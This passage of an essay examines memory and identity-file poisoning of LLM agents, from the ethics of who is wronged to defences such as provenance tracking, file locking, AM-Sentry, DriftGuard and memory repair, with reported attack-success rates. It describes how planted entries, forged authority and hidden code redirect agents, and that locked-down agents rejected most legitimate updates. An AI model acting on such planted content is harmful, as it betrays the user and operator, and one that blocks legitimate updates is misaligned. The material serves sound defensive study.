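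The objection is weaker than it first looks for memory files, even though they are plain text and anyone can restore an old copy in seconds. A backup helps only if somebody knows the attack happened and has a copy from before it. If the planted entry has been in the file for months, the backups may contain it too. Restoring the file also doesn't undo the effects of bad advice the user has already taken.

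### Parity without an extended mind

In *Neuroethics* (2007), the philosopher Neil Levy stated an ethical parity principle in a strong and a weak form. Under the strong form, altering the external things a person thinks with is, other things being equal, ethically equivalent to altering their brain, because the mind extends into the environment (the extended mind thesis). Under the weak form, which does not depend on that thesis, the two are equivalent only to the extent that our reasons for objecting to changes in the brain also apply to changes outside it.

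The weak form is more useful here because it lets us consider the reasons one at a time. We would object to secret brain surgery because the patient didn't consent, can't detect the change, and might be physically injured. The first two reasons also apply to a secretly planted memory entry, but the third doesn't. The victim can also undo a planted entry more easily once she knows about it. Planting an entry is therefore similar to secret surgery but less serious, and we can conclude this without believing that the chatbot's notes are in anyone's mind.

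Lack of consent alone can't explain why the attacker's change is objectionable, however. Clowes and colleagues consider a rule that nobody may alter a person's mental resources without their express prior consent, then describe someone who relies on a display that supplies facts about women's basketball. The manufacturer finds a bug that produces wrong answers and fixes it without asking. If the display is part of the user's mind, the manufacturer has changed her beliefs without her consent, but she would expect a good manufacturer to do that. The same would be true of a chatbot company that quietly deleted a planted advertisement. The explanation must therefore also include whose interests the change serves.

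### Hostile scaffolding

In *Hostile Scaffolding*, Timms and Spurrett base their account on interests and say they are not concerned with the boundaries of minds. They define scaffolding as any external structure that changes what a task demands of someone's thinking. A wall calendar is benign scaffolding if it serves the person using it. Scaffolding is hostile if it serves someone else by undermining the interests of the person doing the task. A badly designed calendar that wastes its owner's time isn't hostile, because nobody gains.

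Their main example is the slot machine. On an honest mechanical machine, players could roughly estimate the odds by watching the reels. Designers later used a random number generator to pick the result and kept the reels as a display. They assigned a disproportionate number of the generator's possible results to losing reel positions, so the machine looked more generous than it was. A 1984 patent openly states this purpose. Players still use the reels to decide whether to keep playing, and the casino profits when they misjudge the odds.

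Sterelny stressed that other people can tamper with our records, but doubted that anyone would often bother to corrupt resources that many people share. Someone who writes a malicious phrasebook can't know who will read it and would hardly profit. Timms and Spurrett answer that this depends on costs and returns, which change with technology. The summary buttons support their answer. A company can add one with free tools at almost no cost, and it doesn't need to choose a victim, since anyone who clicks might later become a customer.

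In *The Extended Cuckoo*, Spurrett compares such exploitation to the way parasites control their hosts' behaviour. The biologist Richard Dawkins considered two routes: signals to the host's senses, such as a cuckoo chick's begging calls, and chemical or other influence from inside the body. Spurrett argues that an animal or person who does some of their thinking with external objects can also be attacked through those objects. An injected web page resembles the chick's call because it affects an agent only while the agent has it in view. A planted entry uses the route Spurrett adds, because the attacker has altered something the agent will later think with.

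### User, operator or agent

The user is the most obvious victim. She asked for help, and the agent gave her help that somebody else had manipulated for their own purposes. This wrongs her as long as people have a right not to be deceived or exploited. The attack may be more serious if the agent's notes are also part of her mind, but it wrongs her even if they aren't.

The operator, meaning the company that runs the agent or the employer who deployed it, also has grounds for complaint, because the attacker has used its system without permission and damaged its customers' trust. This complaint, too, does not depend on whether the agent has a mind. But an operator may have contributed to the harm, for instance by letting a web link write to memory without asking the user, so it can be both a victim of the attacker and answerable to the user.

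Classifying an attack as value tampering doesn't settle who its victim is. The agent is a victim only if it has moral status, which means that how others treat it matters for its own sake. Many philosophers would require it to be capable of feeling, while others might require only that it have aims of its own that can go well or badly. Having values, in the sense of standing dispositions to choose, doesn't show that an agent meets either requirement, so an attacker could change its values while wronging only people. An agent with moral status might also have a complaint about being deceived even if its values stayed the same.

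Another difficulty with saying that the attacker wrongs the agent is that users and developers change agents' identity files all the time, and few people think that a user who rewrites SOUL.md wrongs the agent. The attacker differs from the user mainly in lacking permission, which at present comes from the user or the operator. The simplest explanation of why the attack is wrong is therefore that they did not permit it. Someone who thinks the attack also wrongs the agent would have to say that the agent's own consent counts, and then explain why ordinary editing and retraining are acceptable.

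It is also unclear whom the attacker would have wronged. If each session is a new individual, the victims of a planted entry didn't exist when the attacker planted it. If the identity file helps determine which individual is present, someone who rewrites it before a session might have created a different individual rather than harmed one.

Timms and Spurrett's definition refers to the interests of whoever is doing the task, which seems to raise the same problem. But for difficult cases, they suggest treating the task's success as a local interest. In that limited sense, a planted entry that makes a shopping agent buy the worse product is hostile to the agent, whether or not the agent minds.

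### One planted preference under each scheme

Suppose an accountant clicks a summary button on the website of a company that sells payroll software. Her chatbot saves a note that she prefers this company. A month later she asks which payroll product would suit a client, and the chatbot puts the company first. Microsoft files such prompts under AML.T0080 and also under ATLAS's entry for prompt injection. The other schemes would describe the same events differently:

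| Scheme | Description of the case | What would make it more severe |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2024 label | The model misjudged a request | The model often makes this mistake |
| MITRE | Context poisoning through memory | The entry lasts longer |
| OWASP | Memory poisoning, and perhaps goal hijack | The entry influences more of the agent's work |
| Dash and colleagues | An explicit command saved as a fact about the user, if the button's prompt counts as outside input | The agent saves the note readily and acts on it |
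| Carter and Palermos | Assault, if the chatbot is integrated with her thinking | She and the chatbot work together more closely |
| Levy's weak principle | A secret change to something she thinks with | More of the objections to altering a brain apply |
| Timms and Spurrett | Hostile scaffolding for the task of choosing software | The choice costs her more |

The schemes can disagree about whether anything bad has happened. If the company's product is the best one for the client, the note hasn't undermined the accountant's interests, so the scaffolding isn't hostile in this task. She could still object that someone wrote to her chatbot's memory without her knowledge, and a security team would still want to remove the entry. If the product is poor, all the schemes give some reason for concern, but only calling the act assault would put a marketing department in the same category as a violent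 attacker. That sounds excessive for one bad recommendation, though the law of assault already covers acts as slight as an unwanted touch.

The label would also affect where the accountant takes her complaint. A model safety issue would presumably go to the people who train the chatbot, and a vulnerability to the developer's security team. Neither has any power over the payroll company. If she describes herself as a customer exploited by a seller, she would naturally go to a consumer protection agency. An assault would be a matter for the police, who would first have to find out how closely she worked with the chatbot. In a discussion of mental privacy, Clowes and colleagues point out that to learn which records are part of someone's mind, an outsider has to watch how that person uses them, which is itself an intrusion.

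The extended view would also change the accountant's responsibility to her client. Clowes and colleagues imagine Janet, a recruitment consultant who relies on an AI system that turns out to discriminate between candidates. If the system is only a tool, most of the blame seems to fall on its developer. If it is part of Janet's mind, the biased decisions come from her own thinking, and we normally hold people responsible for that. By the same reasoning, the extended view would make the bad recommendation more fully the accountant's own, while also giving her a more serious complaint against the payroll company. Mele's principle about manipulated people would not excuse her, because it concerns a radical change of character, and a single planted preference is hardly that. Whether or not the chatbot is part of her mind, the client might reasonably ask why she passed on its advice without checking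 it.

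## What does each view imply for defence, and which defences work?

An agent's maintainers can delete a planted note without deciding whether it deceived the agent or changed its values. But to stop the next one, they have to choose what to guard, and the three readings of an attack suggest different priorities.

If planted entries mainly give agents false beliefs about the world, the most useful defence is to check stored claims against something the attacker can't edit, such as a bank's payment history. If they mainly mislead agents about who is giving orders, the agent needs a record of where each entry came from and who authorised it (its provenance), and the user should confirm anything important. If they change what the agent cares about, defenders should restrict who can write to the files that hold its standing priorities, compare those files with an approved version, and restore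 that version after an attack.

### Where the readings agree

The shopping agent needs more than one kind of check. Testing the products would expose the false quality rating, but only asking the user would expose the bonus falsely credited to her. The owner could find the plain bonus only by comparing the agent's scoring rules with the approved ones or by noticing that a stranger had added it.

| Reading | Before the agent saves an entry | Before the agent acts | After an attack |
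|---|---|---|---|
| Factual deception | Check the claim | Verify the facts that the action depends on | Correct the false claim |
| Authority deception | Record who supplied it | Ask the user to confirm | Remove the forged request and ask what the user wants |
| Value tampering | Let only authorised people change priorities | Compare the file with an approved version | Restore the approved version |

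In practice, the views recommend many of the same defences. An outsider shouldn't be able to write to an agent's memory without the user's knowledge, whether the text is a false fact or a new priority. Keeping dated backups and asking the user before an irreversible action help under every view. So does GitHub's warning about hidden characters, because reviewers can't object to a line they can't see.

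The readings imply different defences when the source of an entry is legitimate. If a user honestly tells her agent something false, a fact check would flag the entry but a provenance check would not. An agent may also revise its own principles after a bad experience. The value reading treats this as the most sensitive kind of change, even though nobody has lied or forged anything.

### Telling the agent to be careful

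In their OpenClaw experiment, Wang and colleagues also tested three defences on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model their attacks had succeeded against most often. Each defence was extra text for the agent to read. The first added safety facts to MEMORY.md, such as that refunds are irreversible. The second added principles to AGENTS.md, such as confirming before acting on outside systems. The third was a security skill, GuardianClaw, with a checklist for the agent to go through before any action with serious consequences.

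The table shows how often the agent took the harmful action, depending on which files the researchers had poisoned:

| Defence | Nothing poisoned | Memory or conversation | Identity files | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 89.2% | 85.4% | 88.5% |
| Safety facts | 8.3% | 35.8% | 36.2% | 76.9% |
| Principles | 13.3% | 55.0% | 49.2% | 75.4% |
| Checklist | 1.7% | 17.5% | 9.2% | 63.8% |

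The checklist worked best. Its first item is whether the action can be traced to a clear, specific instruction from the owner. If the agent is relying only on a stored note or a presumed habit, it has to ask. This is the defence that the authority reading implies, but it also stopped most attacks that used false facts, without the agent having to check those facts.

The safety facts did better than the principles, which is more surprising because the facts didn't contradict the planted entries. For example, refunds can be irreversible even if the owner really does issue them every week. Perhaps the facts reminded the model of a reason for caution that it already accepted, which would mean the attack had left that caution in place. They may also have made the agent more hesitant in general, and the same doubt applies to the warning paragraph in *Mind Viruses*.

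The experiment can't settle this, because Wang and colleagues counted any hesitation as a successful defence, including a request for confirmation. They report no matching test of ordinary requests. If an owner does issue weekly refunds, the protected agent might question her every time.

The checklist also had to be loaded into the model's context to help much. When the researchers installed GuardianClaw but left the agent to open it, the agent didn't, and attacks succeeded 77.0% of the time on average, compared with 87.7% without any defence. Even when loaded, the checklist did little against poisoned skills, because many of those attacks relied on hidden code. Wang and colleagues recommend protections outside the model for such cases, such as running scripts in an isolated environment or requiring a person's approval.

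### Locking the files

Developers can try to keep malicious content out of an agent's files instead of teaching the agent to resist it. Wang and colleagues tested one such defence, which they called file protection, on all four of their models. They used both malicious updates and legitimate ones, such as recording a refund policy or a contact's details.

| | Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Opus 4.6 |
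|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious updates saved, no protection | 92.6% | 89.5% | 97.4% | 68.4% |
| Malicious updates saved, with protection | 16.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.2% |
| Legitimate updates saved, no protection | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Legitimate updates saved, with protection | 13.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 10.0% |

On average, the agents saved 5.0% of the malicious updates instead of 87.0%, but they also stopped saving nearly all the legitimate ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that current models can't reliably tell the two apart, and that safety therefore conflicts with an agent's ability to learn.

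That conclusion may be too strong. File protection was only a paragraph in AGENTS.md telling the agent to show the owner any change that could affect later sessions, to wait for approval, and not to write the change in the same message. An agent that followed this instruction would have saved no such change until the owner replied, and the paper doesn't describe any replies. The low figures for legitimate updates may therefore mostly reflect agents waiting as told. The legitimate requests also had the same structure as the malicious ones and came through the same kind of channel, so the agents could tell them apart only by content.

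If an owner did reply, many of the legitimate updates would presumably go through, but the owner would have to read every proposed change. Someone who approves dozens of harmless notes a week might stop reading them closely, and approval would then give little protection against a plausible malicious request.

If an agent's files hold only facts and the user's wishes, locking them makes the agent go out of date. It might keep using an old phone number, or forget that the programmer prefers pnpm. But if the files hold some of the agent's values, locking them removes the main way an agent in use can change its values, which is to edit the files, as OpenClaw's template invites it to do.

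Locking SOUL.md would protect a good privacy rule from attackers. It would also stop the agent from improving that rule after embarrassing its owner, and it would preserve anything an attacker had planted before the lock. We wouldn't usually protect people from manipulation by preventing them from changing their minds. A better defence would separate legitimate changes from illegitimate ones, which requires deciding who has the right to make them. At present the user or the operator has that right, so an agent would need their permission to revise its own principles.

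### Tracking where a memory came from

Parsell's Otto could recognise a forged entry because it wasn't in his handwriting. Provenance tracking is meant to give agents a similar check. It takes more than labelling each file, because agents constantly rewrite what they read.

In *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026), Louck describes an agent that reads a web page and summarises it in its own words. The note now looks like the agent's own harmless memory, so a defence that examines only the note finds nothing wrong. According to *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026), when an agent condenses its experience into short memories, the suspicious wording and the record of the source can disappear while the part that triggers the harmful action survives.

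The two papers propose related solutions. Suppose a supplier emails an agent to say that its bank account has changed, and the agent saves the new number. Together, the two approaches would work like this:

1. **Recording the origin.** Software outside the model labels the email as coming from an untrusted source. The model can't change the label.
2. **Passing the label on.** The agent's note about the new account gets the same label. So does any later summary of the note, and any output from a trusted tool that merely repeats it.
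3. **Tracing the action.** When the user asks the agent to pay the supplier, the software identifies which memory supplied the account number.
4. **Comparing authority with risk.** A payment is a high-risk action, and an outsider's email doesn't have enough authority to support it. The software blocks the payment before it happens.

The third step prevents the agent from treating a genuine memory as authority for a planted one. The user may have told the agent to pay this supplier every month, but that instruction doesn't authorise the new account number. In the paper on laundering, the check therefore applies to the particular details of each action.

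Provenance tracking separates how useful a memory is from what the agent may do because of it. The agent could still mention the supplier's email to the user. But the supplier may really have changed banks, and a system that never let the agent act on outside information would be of little use in an office. Louck criticises an earlier system, MemLineage, for offering no way to act on legitimate information from an untrusted source. One obvious way is to ask the user to confirm the new number.

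The origin label also has to be correct. Microsoft says its protections for Copilot include distinguishing the user's instructions from outside content, filtering out known injection patterns, letting users see and control memories, and monitoring for new attacks. But a "Summarize with AI" button sends a company's words as the user's own message. A provenance system would have to record that a link had filled in the prompt, or it would give the company the user's authority.

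Checking provenance is the natural defence against authority deception. It would also catch many attempts to change an agent's values, since strangers have no right to set them. It can't prevent harm from a true memory with an innocent source, such as the note about skimming novels in the tool-drift experiment.

### Judging each memory before saving it

A defence can also treat source as one factor among several, as AM-Sentry does against the GhostWriter attack. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) tested 16 attacks on a simulated office assistant that handled email and calendar invitations, using five memory designs, each running on four models. The agents saved the planted content about 98% of the time, and the attacks took effect about 60% of the time. A detector trained to spot prompt injection flagged none of the planted messages.

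AM-Sentry has a policy for saving memories and an optional screen for retrieving them. The policy comes in three levels of strictness. At the lowest, a language model simply decides whether a memory is likely to be useful. At the middle level, the model scores the memory's origin, trustworthiness, type and usefulness, and a fixed formula decides whether to save it. The risk part of the formula is

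risk = type × (1 − origin).

An instruction has the highest type score, 1.0. If it comes from the user, whose origin score is also 1.0, the risk is 1.0 × (1 − 1.0) = 0. If the same instruction comes in an untrusted email, with an origin score of 0.2, the risk is 1.0 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.8. This is above the limit of 0.6, so the software rejects the instruction. The same words can pass or fail depending on who sent them, as the authority reading implies they should.

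The strictest policy combines advice from all three readings. A model scores each memory on seven criteria, including whether anyone can verify it, whether it contradicts other memories, how trustworthy its source is, and whether it could change the agent's behaviour. A second model then looks for signs that the content has manipulated the first. As a further check, the retrieval screen has a model review each memory the agent is about to use.

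This policy alone reduced the share of attacks that got into memory to 15% on average for the three larger models. Adding the retrieval screen brought the attacks' overall success rate below 12%. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, applied the strict policy poorly and admitted 77% of the attacks to memory, though the retrieval screen cut their final success rate to 20%. How well the defence works therefore depends heavily on the model doing the judging.

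Torres and colleagues measured usefulness with questions and tasks from a simulated working week in which some deadlines and meetings changed. They report results in most detail for one of the five memory designs. With that design, the stricter settings lowered most models' scores for matching the correct answers by only 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The agents also remained about as good at choosing the right tool.

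That is a far smaller loss than file protection seemed to cause, though the two experiments measured different things. Torres and colleagues tested whether agents could keep up with changing facts, but not whether they could still adopt better principles, which a policy that gives instructions a low score might prevent. Their scale for trusting sources covers users, colleagues, clients and strangers, but not the agent itself, so it is unclear how AM-Sentry would treat the agent's own proposals. Those proposals matter if an agent's files hold some of its values.

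Torres and colleagues chose the weights in their formulas by intuition and didn't test attackers who knew about the defence. Their results show that careful judgement at the point of saving can work against these attacks, but probably overstate how well it would work against a determined attacker.

### Keeping a record to compare against

If the value reading is right, defenders should compare an agent's files with an approved version. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more general design, Stability and Safety-Governed Memory (SSGM). It puts a layer of software between the agent and its memory, so the agent can't read or write memory directly.

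When the agent proposes a new memory, the software rejects it if it contradicts a set of protected core facts. When the agent looks something up, the software finds the most relevant memories, then removes any that are too old, lack a trusted source, or belong to someone the current user has no right to read about. The software also keeps both a working memory that the agent updates and a permanent log of what the agent originally observed. The software can add to this log, but nobody can rewrite it.

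The log guards against gradual distortion. In one of the paper's examples, a user says they like mildly spicy food. A summary drops the word "mildly", a later one says the user loves very spicy food, and the agent eventually suggests wings made with one of the world's hottest peppers. SSGM would periodically compare the working memory with the log and correct the memory.

Lam and colleagues measure drift by turning the memory and the original record into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then subtracting the similarity of the two lists from 1. If each rewrite adds at most ε of drift, T rewrites can add at most T × ε. If the software corrects the memory every N rewrites, drift can't exceed about N × ε plus any error the correction leaves. With ε = 0.001, 500 rewrites could produce a drift of up to 0.5, while correcting the memory every 20 rewrites would limit it to about 0.02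 plus the leftover error.

This argument assumes that each correction works, which is hard to ensure. It also covers only distortion that builds up through rewriting. A permanent log of what the agent observed would contain an attacker's web page exactly as the agent read it, so restoring the memory to match the log would not by itself remove the attack. The log would still help investigators find out when the page arrived and what the memory contained before then.

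Lam and colleagues present SSGM as a conceptual design, with hypotheses for others to test but no experimental results. They expect the contradiction check to slow down writes to memory, and suggest running some checks in the background. They also warn that a strict check could reject legitimate updates, such as a user's change of address, and say that distinguishing drift from a real update is an open problem.

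The same problem would arise for values, perhaps in a worse form. If OpenClaw's privacy boundary were among the protected facts, the software would have grounds to reject an entry that ranked openness above privacy, but it would have the same grounds to reject the owner's own decision to relax the boundary. Unlike a change of address, which someone can check against an outside fact, a change of values may rest only on the decision of whoever is entitled to make it.

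SSGM's rule for removing old memories could also remove important ones that are rarely used. It lowers a memory's score the longer the agent goes without retrieving it, using the formula exp(−(t/η)^κ), where t is the time since the last retrieval and η and κ set the speed and shape of the decline. If η is 30 days and κ is 1, a memory that the agent hasn't used for 60 days scores about 0.14. That may be sensible for an old meeting time, but a rule about how to handle a medical emergency might go unused for years and still be just as important.

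### Finding the memory behind an action

An agent's owner may see a harmful action without knowing which of several memories caused it. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent retrieves five memories before booking a flight. One looks suspicious but is harmless. Another, which looks like routine information, supplies an attacker's payment address. The agent reports a successful booking but leaks the user's login details.

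The most direct way to find the poisoned memory is to change one memory, rerun the task, and see whether the result changes. The test for a stored value works much the same way, by removing a line from a file. But testing every memory this way before every action would be far too slow.

Pan and colleagues therefore do the slow work in advance:

1. They take a recorded task and return to the moment before the agent acted.
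2. They let the agent continue once with its original memories, and once with a single memory rewritten to remove anything suspicious while keeping its harmless content.
3. They record four differences: whether the agent's next action changed, whether an attack stopped working, whether a violation of policy disappeared, and whether a failed task now succeeded.
4. They repeat this three times for each memory and keep the majority result.
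5. They train a fairly small language model to predict these differences from what is available before the agent acts.

When the agent is in use, the trained model gives each retrieved memory four scores. If any score is above a threshold, another model rewrites that memory before the agent continues.

Pan and colleagues tested this against three kinds of attack on three sets of tasks. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded between 19.7% and 77.4% of the time. With DriftGuard, they succeeded between 3.3% and 6.2% of the time. The table gives the results for one kind, in which a planted memory lies dormant until a sensitive topic comes up:

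| Set of tasks | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, DriftGuard | Task success, no defence | Task success, DriftGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem2ActBench | 77.4% | 3.3% | 11.5% | 56.1% |
| STATE-Bench | 23.4% | 6.2% | 45.7% | 54.0% |
| DBBench | 35.8% | 5.5% | 42.5% | 60.3% |

DriftGuard added an average of 1.52 seconds and 986 tokens to each task. Most of the delay came from rewriting memories rather than scoring them. Having a language model inspect the memories directly took 8.53 seconds and worked less well.

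It was less successful at picking out the harmful memory. On MPBench, the test collection that accompanies the June 2026 taxonomy, about 4% of one agent's memories were harmful. At a setting that wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless memories, it caught 55% of the harmful ones. Out of 1,000 memories, it would flag about 23 harmful ones and 96 harmless ones, and miss about 18 harmful ones.

Rewriting makes such errors more tolerable than deletion would, because a harmless memory can keep its useful content when it is rewritten. But when Pan and colleagues set the threshold so low that the software rewrote nearly every memory, the agents' task success collapsed. They also acknowledge that their method considers memories one at a time and isn't guaranteed to be safe in unfamiliar settings.

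DriftGuard checks for an entry's effects on the agent's actions, so it works without diagnosing whether the entry deceives the agent or changes its values. This helps an engineer who needs to stop a payment, but it also means that a positive result doesn't show which reading is right.

A change in an agent's actions does not alone show that something is wrong, since a genuine value should change what the agent does. DriftGuard uses other models and task rules to decide what counts as suspicious or as a violation. If an owner had approved an unusual priority, someone would need to tell DriftGuard, or it might quietly rewrite the entry that expressed that priority.

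### What repair requires

The simplest way to clean up an agent's memory after a successful attack is often to ask the agent to do it. *MEMSECBENCH* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works in 310 cases, using 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model. On average, the malicious content stayed in memory in 84.2% of cases and went on to cause the intended harm in 50.3%.

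The researchers then returned to the poisoned memory as it was before any harm had occurred and asked the agent in general terms to repair it, without naming the planted content. They judged the result by examining the memory itself, not the agent's claims about what it had deleted. The malicious content was gone or harmless in 86.3% of the poisoned cases. But the agent kept all the legitimate memories it should have kept in only 62.5% of cases, and it met both conditions in 56.1%.

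Out of 100 poisoned memories, the agents repaired about 56 properly, removing the attack and keeping everything legitimate. In about 30, they removed the attack but also lost something legitimate. In about 6, they kept everything legitimate but left the attack in place, and in about 7 they failed at both. A test that checked only for the planted entry would have counted the 30 or so that lost legitimate content as successes.

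These losses matter more if the files hold values. Suppose an agent removes a planted order to share the user's messages and accidentally also deletes the user's request to keep her health information private. The repair then does the same damage as a deletion attack like Rehberger's.

Repair rates depended heavily on the agent software. With the memory system A-MEM and the model GPT-5.5, OpenClaw properly repaired 93.3% of the poisoned memories, while Hermes Agent repaired 24.0%. When Chen and colleagues replaced OpenClaw's own memory with A-MEM, using a DeepSeek model, repair improved much more than resistance to attack. Successful repairs rose from 46.3% to 87.6%, while successful attacks fell only from 59.0% to 56.5%. They ran each case once, and a language model did most of the judging. It agreed with each of two human judges about 91% of the time.

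Sometimes the right repair is to correct what the agent saved. In another of the paper's examples, a PDF contains payment instructions that are valid only until 30 June. The agent saves the instructions without the date, so a temporary arrangement becomes a standing rule, and an invoice in July goes to the wrong account. Removing the rule on 1 July would prevent this, as long as the agent kept the supplier's other details. Saving the date with the instructions would also have prevented it.

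Deleting a false fact may also leave a gap. If an attacker has altered a medical history, removing the altered version doesn't restore the original, so the agent needs the correct history from a doctor or a backup. If the attacker has forged a request instead, the user may need to say what she wants, because the forged entry may have replaced a real preference.

A further difficulty is that the agent may have summarised the planted entry, linked it to other notes, or used it to write a new skill. Chen and colleagues searched the whole memory system for the meaning of the malicious content, which is a better test than searching for the original wording. It would still miss effects outside the memory system, such as the scheduled task that kept rewriting SOUL.md in Zenity's attack. Provenance tracking could help here as well as with prevention. If the software had recorded the source of each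 entry, an investigator could trace a planted entry to everything the agent derived from it.

Microsoft suggests that users consider clearing the entire memory after clicking a questionable link. That removes a planted entry but also every legitimate one, so it would fail the other half of Chen and colleagues' test. The loss may be acceptable to someone whose chatbot remembers a few favourite recipes, but an agent that has worked with its owner for a year would lose much more.

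Restoring an approved version has a similar drawback, because the owner loses every good change made since it was approved. The owner can limit the loss by saving versions often and reviewing the differences line by line. Even with a clean file, the agent may not have its earlier priorities back, because the repair may have changed a line that nobody realised was important. The owner could check by giving the repaired agent some of the close choices it faced before the attack, such as whether to forward a useful but private message, and seeing whether it makes the same decisions.
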